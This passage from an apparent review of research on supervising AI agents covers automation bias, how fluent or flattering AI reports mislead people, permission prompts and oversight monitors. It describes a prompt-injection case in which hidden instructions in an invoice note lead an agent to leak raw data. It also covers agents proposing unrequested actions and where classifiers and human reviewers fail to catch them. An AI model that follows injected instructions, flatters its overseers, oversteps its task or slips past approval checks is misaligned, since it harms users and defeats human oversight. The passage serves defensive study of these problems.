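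Skitka's group found both kinds of error again in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average, participants missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. Neither working in pairs nor being ordered to verify helped, but explaining both kinds of error in advance led participants to follow fewer wrong instructions.

### Whether expertise protects people

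Professional pilots have also followed a false automated alert, though they have more experience than students and more at stake. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the main result. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that there were five other indicators of a fire.

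The pilots themselves did not think the danger of ignoring a real fire justified the shutdowns. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. These false memories are troubling because a pilot who remembers checking has no reason to check more carefully next time. They also suggest that asking supervisors how they reached a decision is a poor way to find out whether they looked at the evidence.

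Aviation Today reports another experiment, by different researchers, in which a quarter of the pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with three quarters of the crews whose equipment sensed problems automatically. Both groups were professionals, so the equipment seems to have made the difference.

In medicine, expertise gives some protection against wrong automated advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misclassified most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

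In a larger experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from descriptions. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by about 11. Both medical experiments used written or recorded cases, so the doctors could not examine patients or call a colleague, and their mistakes could not harm anyone.

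In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not remove complacency. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors.

These results are easier to reconcile if expertise helps with some parts of oversight and not others. An experienced radiologist can form an independent opinion of the image and check a wrong suggestion against it. Expertise helps a pilot less if they never look at the other indicators. The experiments did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, an accountant supervising an expense agent would judge a hotel receipt better than a novice once both had opened it, but would be no more likely to open it.

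### When people rely too little on a machine

People also reject help that would improve their work. Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and introduced "disuse" as its counterpart. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) describes disuse as anything from using automation less than one should to abandoning it for manual work. Disuse tends to occur when people expect a lot from a machine and then see it make unexpected errors, or when they trust their own ability more than the machine's.

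According to Drnec and colleagues, most people keep using automation, and benefit from it, as long as its errors are predictable and stay at a steady rate of about 30% or less. People monitor a system more closely when it often fails to raise an alarm, but when it raises many false alarms, they become less willing to act on its alarms and spend time and attention verifying them first.

People's reported trust in automation is a poor guide to how closely they monitor it or whether they follow its advice. Drnec and colleagues cite people who reported high trust in a system but chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system because they were busy. Skitka's students similarly underrated the aid but followed its advice. A company therefore can't tell whether staff check their agents' work from a survey showing that they are suitably sceptical of the agents.

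In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 participants to choose job candidates with the help of scores that seemed to come from an algorithm. Participants could change the scores, which for some of them were biased against certain applicants. When asked directly, about 60% of those given biased scores had not noticed the bias. Even so, the group as a whole changed more scores than participants who saw unbiased ones. *Michael is better than Mehmet* suggests this may be because people see that similarly qualified applicants have different scores without working out the pattern behind the differences. Such corrections help the applicants whose scores someone happens to adjust, but they do not lead anyone to report the fault or switch the system off.

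The same paper describes an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found no general automation bias. Participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative assessment of a person when that person belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This challenges the idea that people defer to machines as such. Automation bias probably describes technical monitoring better than it describes decisions in which people already have a view, because people have no reason to prefer one gauge reading over another but may prefer a particular judgement about a person.

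Over-reliance and under-reliance both lower the quality of joint work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combinations tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks and showed more promise on tasks that involved creating content. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own.

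The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. If the pattern holds, a person's corrections will do net harm on more tasks as models improve. The meta-analysis measured performance on ordinary tasks, so a supervisor who slightly lowers an agent's average accuracy may still be worth having if they stop one ruinous payment. But the pattern suggests that supervisors should not override an agent on every small doubt.

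### How supervising an agent differs from these tasks

The experiments show that automation can cause people to miss things they would otherwise have caught. They do not measure how often an agent's supervisor will miss a failure, and supervising an agent differs from the laboratory tasks in some ways that make misses more likely and others that make them less likely.

The laboratory task was easier than the supervisor's in several ways. Skitka's students had to recognise three types of event, had practised on all of them with feedback, and could check any instruction by looking at another part of the screen. Nothing like a gauge in the red zone reveals the split hotel receipt, and nobody trained the supervisor to look for that failure. The aid also failed on 12 of the 100 events, about once every five and a half minutes, while a good agent fails less often, which makes each failure easier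 to miss.

In other ways the laboratory task was harder than supervising an agent. The students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge and could not pause the flight, review what had happened, undo a mistake or choose what the aid covered. Someone who supervises an agent can often do all of these things, and may also know the work well and be accountable for the result. The monitoring experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well a supervisor will audit expenses on Friday with the trace open.

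The sessions were also short. Skitka's flights lasted a little over an hour in total. Participants in the 1993 experiment worked for two hours, and complacency appeared after only about 20 minutes, so months of smooth operation could plausibly make it much worse. But people who use an agent for months can also learn where it tends to fail, which no participant had time to do.

Finally, Skitka's aid gave short instructions without reasons, whereas an agent usually explains what it is doing. These explanations might help, since *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites work in which people were more prone to complacency when a highly reliable aid did not explain its behaviour. But in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did not clearly help clinicians when the AI model was biased. Half of the clinicians saw highlighted areas on the patient's X-ray that explained the AI's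 predictions. Their accuracy still fell by about 9 percentage points with the biased model, compared with 11 for clinicians who saw no explanation, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

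## Experiments on how fluent AI text affects judgement

An AI agent reports in full, well-organised sentences whether or not its work is sound. Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read. Newer experiments test how people respond to AI answers that are well written but wrong.

### Why ease of reading works as a cue

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. In a 1999 experiment, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the hard-to-read ones true at chance level, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

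*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites research in which judging by ease worked well because ease was correlated with something useful in the environment. It also argues that readers still trust fluent text as if it took effort to produce. A clear, detailed account of a payment used to take some effort, and someone who had made the payment could write one more easily, but a language model can describe a payment it invented just as smoothly.

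In the same paper's experiment, 81 people rated a model's fluent false statements 6.28 on average and true ones 5.78, a difference small enough to be chance. They could not tell the two apart, but this alone does not prove that fluency was the reason.

Fluent text can affect a supervisor in several ways. Suppose the expense agent splits a hotel charge to get round the cap, then states in its closing message that every receipt complied with company policy. The supervisor may believe the false statement, feel surer than the evidence allows (which can happen even when a statement is true), or never open the receipts, whatever they think of the message. Researchers can detect false beliefs from wrong answers and overconfidence by comparing people's confidence ratings with their accuracy, but to detect missing checks they have to record whether people look at the evidence. These problems also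 need different remedies, since making the supervisor open the receipts does little good if they then find the agent's reason for the split convincing.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

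In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles each. 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On about half the puzzles, chosen at random, hidden instructions made the chatbot confidently give the tempting wrong answer with a short rationale. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, a conventionally large difference (Cohen's h = 0.81). They opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles, and then adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

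Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Overall accuracy rose by only about 5 points, less than half as much as confidence, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds per puzzle. Under this time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was correct and 12% when it was wrong.

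In a third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without payment or feedback. Payment and feedback made people more accurate in general but did not reduce the harm from a wrong answer. The paid group got 64% right on a puzzle they solved without the chatbot and 46% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, while the unpaid group got 42% and 31%.

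"Surrender" is a stronger word than the main results justify. Someone who studies the chatbot's rationale and finds it convincing gives the same wrong answer as someone who never reads it. The chatbot's wrong answers were also ones that people find tempting, so some participants would have given them without the chatbot. The accuracy figures are better evidence of false belief than of a failure to check. The third experiment gives more support to the idea of surrender, because people rejected more wrong answers once they had a reason to try, but the feedback had also shown them that the chatbot made mistakes.

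### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

A supervisor who realises they don't know something has a reason to check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether an AI answer stops people realising this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose these details because the language model they used got them wrong almost every time.

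In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. A later experiment with 812 people also measured confidence. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
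| No AI, no payment | 28% | 17% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 10% | 1% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 33% | 21% | 37.7 |
| AI available, payment | 17% | 2% | 73.5 |

People's confidence roughly matched their accuracy without AI but far exceeded it with AI. At these stakes, it made sense for participants to answer only when they were more likely to be right than wrong, but paid participants with AI declined almost no questions and were usually wrong. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as an agent's messages do, and the share of questions that unpaid participants declined fell from 35% to 1%.

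Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that. The newer models the researchers tested often answered every question correctly except the hardest one, so trusting an AI may have been a reasonable habit that failed on unusual questions. If so, participants lacked knowledge of where the system fails.

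Knowing the subject gives people some protection against being misled. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how often attempts to persuade people succeeded when they argued for the truth and when they argued against it. Arguing for the truth succeeded only about 1 percentage point more often with people who were 50% confident in their own position, but about 17 points more often with people who were 90% confident. This fits the mammogram experiment, in which experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did. It also suggests that a supervisor who lost knowledge in the way Bainbridge described would be more easily persuaded by errors.

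### Length, confident wording and flattery

These experiments compare having an AI answer with not having one, so they cannot isolate the features of style that matter.

The length of an AI's answer may affect judgement less than expected. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, answers tailored to the user were 21 words longer than the others, but neither length nor readability predicted how much the assistant persuaded people. That difference is small, so the result is weak evidence about agent logs of several thousand words.

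*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared a model's messages with those of people paid to persuade. The model's messages were more persuasive. They were also much longer and had more complex sentences, so ease of reading seems an unlikely explanation. The paper suggests that confident wording contributed, because people tend to see confident speakers as more knowledgeable. It also cites research in which this advantage reversed once a confident speaker turned out to be wrong. The model, unlike the human persuaders, became less persuasive over the course of the experiment.

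Text can also become more polished as it passes from one AI model to another. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive. Readers saw either the originals or versions that had passed through a long chain of models. They rated the processed versions of both texts as more credible, by 0.5 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, and the cautious text had become more assertive. An agent that repeatedly summarises its own work could lose caveats in the same way. For example, its closing message might omit an earlier note that one receipt was hard to read. The ratings measured credibility, so they do not show that readers made worse decisions.

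Keeping those doubts in the text helps only if they mark the claims that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and expresses uncertainty about 10. If 8 of the uncertain claims are wrong, the supervisor can find most of the errors by checking a tenth of the work. If only one is wrong, checking them is no better than checking 10 claims at random. People may also pay little attention to such signals. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied experts answering questions in their own field with AI help. It found that confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and that how much confidence mattered depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation.

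Citations can mislead in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. A citation helps readers check an answer only if they open it. Flattery is harder to check because the agent may not warn the supervisor about a mistake. If a supervisor asks, "The hotel charge was fine, wasn't it?", an agent that tends to agree may say yes even if the charge was a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also point to real conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users rated favourably even though their beliefs or actions drifted further from reality.

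Other readers distrust AI text too much. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites an experiment in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people think they were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. This general suspicion does not help a supervisor identify which statements in an agent's report are false.

### When explanations help

A good explanation should give the supervisor something to test. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, or 2 to 4 percentage points. According to the paper, however, this does not show that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

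Accuracy can rise simply because people follow a good adviser more often. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and a person follows it 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The person gets 56% right. If explanations lead them to follow it 70% of the time, they get 62% right, but they also accept 70% of its wrong answers instead of 60%. For a supervisor whose main job is to stop rare, serious errors, the higher accuracy may not be worth accepting more wrong answers.

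Explanations can also persuade people without improving their decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. A written rationale made the AI's recommendations more persuasive, but the evaluators' decisions were no more accurate. Expertise may limit this effect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which AI explanations increased automation bias among lay people, but experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice.

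An explanation can take the place of checking without changing what people decide. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked users' eyes as they considered AI advice about a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, users looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They accepted about as much advice as before and felt no more confident, so a study that measured only decisions and confidence would have missed this shift in attention.

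There are also signs of this outside the laboratory. *Anthropic Study Reveals Users Skip Critical Checks on AI-Generated Code* (Dicki, 2026) reports an analysis of 9,830 conversations with Claude. Users questioned Claude's reasoning 3.1 percentage points less often when it produced something finished, such as a document or code. The conversations may have differed in other ways, so the polish of the output is only one possible cause.

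In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with the AI's advice 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they did not. They chose whether to use the evidence, so they may have turned to it when they already doubted the advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more also relied more on its recommendation, with a correlation of 0.425.

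Explanations are most useful when testing them is easier than redoing the work. An expense supervisor can't test "I filed this carefully in line with policy", but can check "the receipt shows $260 and the policy allows $200" against two documents in seconds. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, an explanation's grounding in evidence was the only feature that predicted both whether the AI was right and whether people trusted it. The experts in that study relied on the AI too little more often than too much. They were misled in 1.7% of the cases where that could have happened, and missed a chance to benefit from the AI in 3.9%.

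People do not always want explanations that would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, using an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations made their decisions more accurate.

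### From single answers to an hour's work

These experiments differ from overseeing an agent in three ways. Each puzzle or film question was separate, whereas an agent's mistaken assumption can affect every later step. The AI was also deliberately made wrong half the time or nearly always, so its fluent statements deserved less trust than a good agent's. Finally, a supervisor can usually open the agent's sources, but participants trying to remember a football shirt had no sources to check.

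Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) used a task closer to an agent's real work in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from Anthropic. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would argue for, and its instructions required it to argue honestly.

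The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time and the other option 14% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would match it half the time by chance, so the gap of about 72 percentage points reflects the agent's influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, adds that in 39% of decisions the specialists neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

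Afterwards, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory does not explain why so few mentioned it. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant, but the options it had argued for in the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

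The study shows that the specialists often let the agent settle a question they were supposed to consider themselves. Both options were defensible, so the specialists did not have to believe anything false to do this, and a supervisor who looked only for errors would find nothing wrong.

The agent also improved the work in other respects. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A company that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence could end up with much worse analyses. But KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it wasn't told to take a side. If many analysts use the same agent, they may reach the same conclusion because the agent favours certain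 options, and a manager could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

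## Experiments on approval prompts for AI agents

A permission prompt protects people only if they read it and it contains the information they need to decide. Researchers studied both conditions in ordinary software long before AI agents existed.

### Permission screens, consent dialogs and security warnings

Android phones used to list everything an app could access before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and watched another 25 people install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and only 3% of the survey respondents could correctly answer three questions about what permissions meant. But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when the permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

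Habit seems to be part of the reason people approve prompts without scrutiny. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People consented more blindly the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, and less often when the wording was polite or the buttons stressed that the choice was voluntary. Small obstacles also affect what people choose. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin randomly varied website cookie banners and found that putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards easier options.

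Browser security warnings are more effective. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed over 25 million of them and found that users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. But in the same study, Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's encryption, compared with 33% for Firefox users, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*. The two browsers have different users, so design may not explain the whole difference.

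An agent's permission prompt is more like a licence agreement than a malware warning, because it appears often and nearly always concerns something harmless, whereas malware warnings are rare and are about a specific danger.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people notice a dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

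Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the commands to its action classifier, a model that judges each proposed action so that the user doesn't have to, and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
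|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding them to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The lower number suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

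Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic does not report randomizing when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Evidence from real work also suggests approval fatigue. In *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), reviewers of code written by AI agents approved 30.1% of it in their early reviews and 36.8% in later ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts.

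The testers had less reason to be careful than most supervisors, because they did not own the code and would have lost nothing if a command had wrecked a test environment. Some may have noticed the danger and approved anyway. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, so they should have been more likely to refuse. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the result to support making the classifier the default. Ownership would need to have a very large effect to close a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often engineers would stop a command aimed at their own database.

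The comparison also leaves out safe commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment.

The classifier did much worse on subtler cases in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents maintenance tasks, such as clearing out old files, and defined in advance which objects each task allowed them to change. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded those limits and blocked 19 of the 52 that stayed within them. Codex's equivalent approved 78 of the 84 actions that exceeded the limits.

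Across the three products, 132 of the 143 actions that exceeded the limits broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier tool calls. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. The user would have known this rule, which a classifier could not reliably infer, so a person could do better than the classifier, provided the prompt showed whose files the agent was about to delete.

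Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the experiment, because reviewing one proposed change to a company's servers is a different task from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

### Fewer prompts in plainer words

People did much better in an experiment with short sessions and everyday language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

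One group of 34 people answered a prompt for every action. They refused 142 of the 238 unrequested actions (60%) and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, taking about 8 seconds per prompt. Their sessions were short, the descriptions were plain, and more than a third of the actions were worth questioning, whereas Anthropic's testers were looking for a single bad command. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Some approvals of unrequested actions were also sensible. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

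Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant was running. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that they were prompted about. Including actions already decided by their rules, 60% of the unrequested actions went through, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt.

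People who have written rules may feel protected by them. Yan's data are not enough to tell whether this is true, and the comparison is not fully random, because recruitment for the rule-writing group continued after it had stopped for the others. People in all the groups said they felt highly in control, so that feeling did not indicate how much the assistant had done wrong without being stopped.

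### Prompts that nobody can answer from what they show

Even a careful user can judge only what the prompt shows. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks* that a user who clicks "always allow" for a file-search tool may be thinking of one project folder. But the permission covers every use of the tool, so the agent can later search the whole home directory without asking. They built prompts that offer narrower choices, such as allowing searches only within the current folder. In a study, 16 participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with ordinary prompts.

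Narrower permissions do not help when every detail of the proposed action is acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, a type of attack called prompt injection, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. Later, it asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

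The user has approved this recipient and allowed the agent to send email, and the file has the expected name. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can spot in the request itself.

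To catch the invoice leak, a reviewer needs to know the original restriction, the exact action and the history that connects them. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows all three. It displays the user's restriction word for word, along with the actual tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

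Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four versions of the prompt, with 20 people on each. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
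| Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Supplying the evidence accounted for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points of improvement between the first version and the last. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions than people with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so there may be no difference. Each group approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

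Even with the ledger, the best version, participants approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, although they were expecting trouble and had only a dozen decisions to make. They also took twice as long as with the short description and refused more legitimate actions. If the same rates held for 1,000 actions, 10 of them unsafe, reviewers with the ledger would stop about 8 of the unsafe actions, compared with 4 or 5 for reviewers with the short description. They would also refuse about 58 more legitimate actions and, at the median times, spend nearly five more hours. Showing this much evidence is therefore easier to justify for a few consequential actions than for every file an agent opens.

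The study assumed that the ledger's statements were true. In real use, software has to produce those statements, and Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor for doing this separately. The monitor records each tool call and tracks which files came from which, so it can still trace a copied or renamed file to its sources. In the invoice case, it also has to consider how the agent made the file, because a genuine file of totals comes from the raw rows too. When its records are incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown".

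The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It also wrongly flagged 5 of 120 legitimate actions. It caught 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. Without its record of earlier events, it caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions by itself, including those it was unsure about. Without the monitor, two agents built on small open models carried out unsafe actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks. With it, they did so in 6 and 7, and each completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Much of the protection therefore needed no human judgement. But the monitor depends on a complete record. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every uncertain case cut completion of legitimate tasks to 77%.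 Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong ledger statement.

### When to ask

If people can examine only a limited number of prompts properly, the timing of those prompts within a task matters. *When Should Users Check?* treats this as a scheduling problem. In a preliminary study, eight people supervised agents on five tasks each and usually followed the same routine. They checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

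A late check means more steps to search and more work to redo, while frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the supervisor has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is:

time to confirm step *j*
+ (chance that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct) × (expected time to finish from *j*)
+ for each step *m* between them, (chance that the first error is at *m*) × (time to inspect the steps up to *m* + time to correct *m* + time to redo *m* to *j* + expected time to finish from *m* − 1)

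The model works backwards from the end of the task and picks the next check that makes this total smallest.

In a hypothetical two-step task, an agent reads the amount on a receipt and then fills in a form. Each step is correct 90% of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, and redoing one takes 20. The time to explain a correction can be left out, because the supervisor has to correct every error no matter when the check comes.

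With a check after each step, the expected time *T* for one step satisfies *T* = 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 20 + *T*), where *T* appears on both sides because the redone step might also fail. That gives 13.9 seconds for one step, or 27.8 seconds for both.

With a single check at the end, there is a 10% chance that the first error is in step one, which means inspecting one step, redoing two and starting again. There is a 9% chance that it is in step two, which means inspecting two steps, redoing one and checking that one again. The expected time *E* is then:

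*E* = 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 40 + *E*) + 0.09 × (10 + 20 + 13.9)

This comes to 20.5 seconds, so the single check is better. If each step were correct only 60% of the time, the single check would take 72.0 seconds and checking each step would take 66.7. The two methods take the same time when each step is correct about 70% of the time.

Checks along the way are more useful in longer tasks, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without an error only 35% of the time. For a 16-step image-editing task, the recommended schedule under the model was to check almost every step when reliability was 70% or lower, and only once, at the end, when it reached 99%.

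The researchers then tested the schedule on 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them to a single check at the end. Scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

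Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, which favours checking. The model also assumes that a supervisor who looks at a faulty result will recognise the fault. In the preliminary study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they had little else to do. If supervisors were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, most checks would take time without catching anything, and the model's best schedule would no longer be the best in practice. Fewer prompts might make people pay more attention to each one, but the model does not include that effect.

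### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

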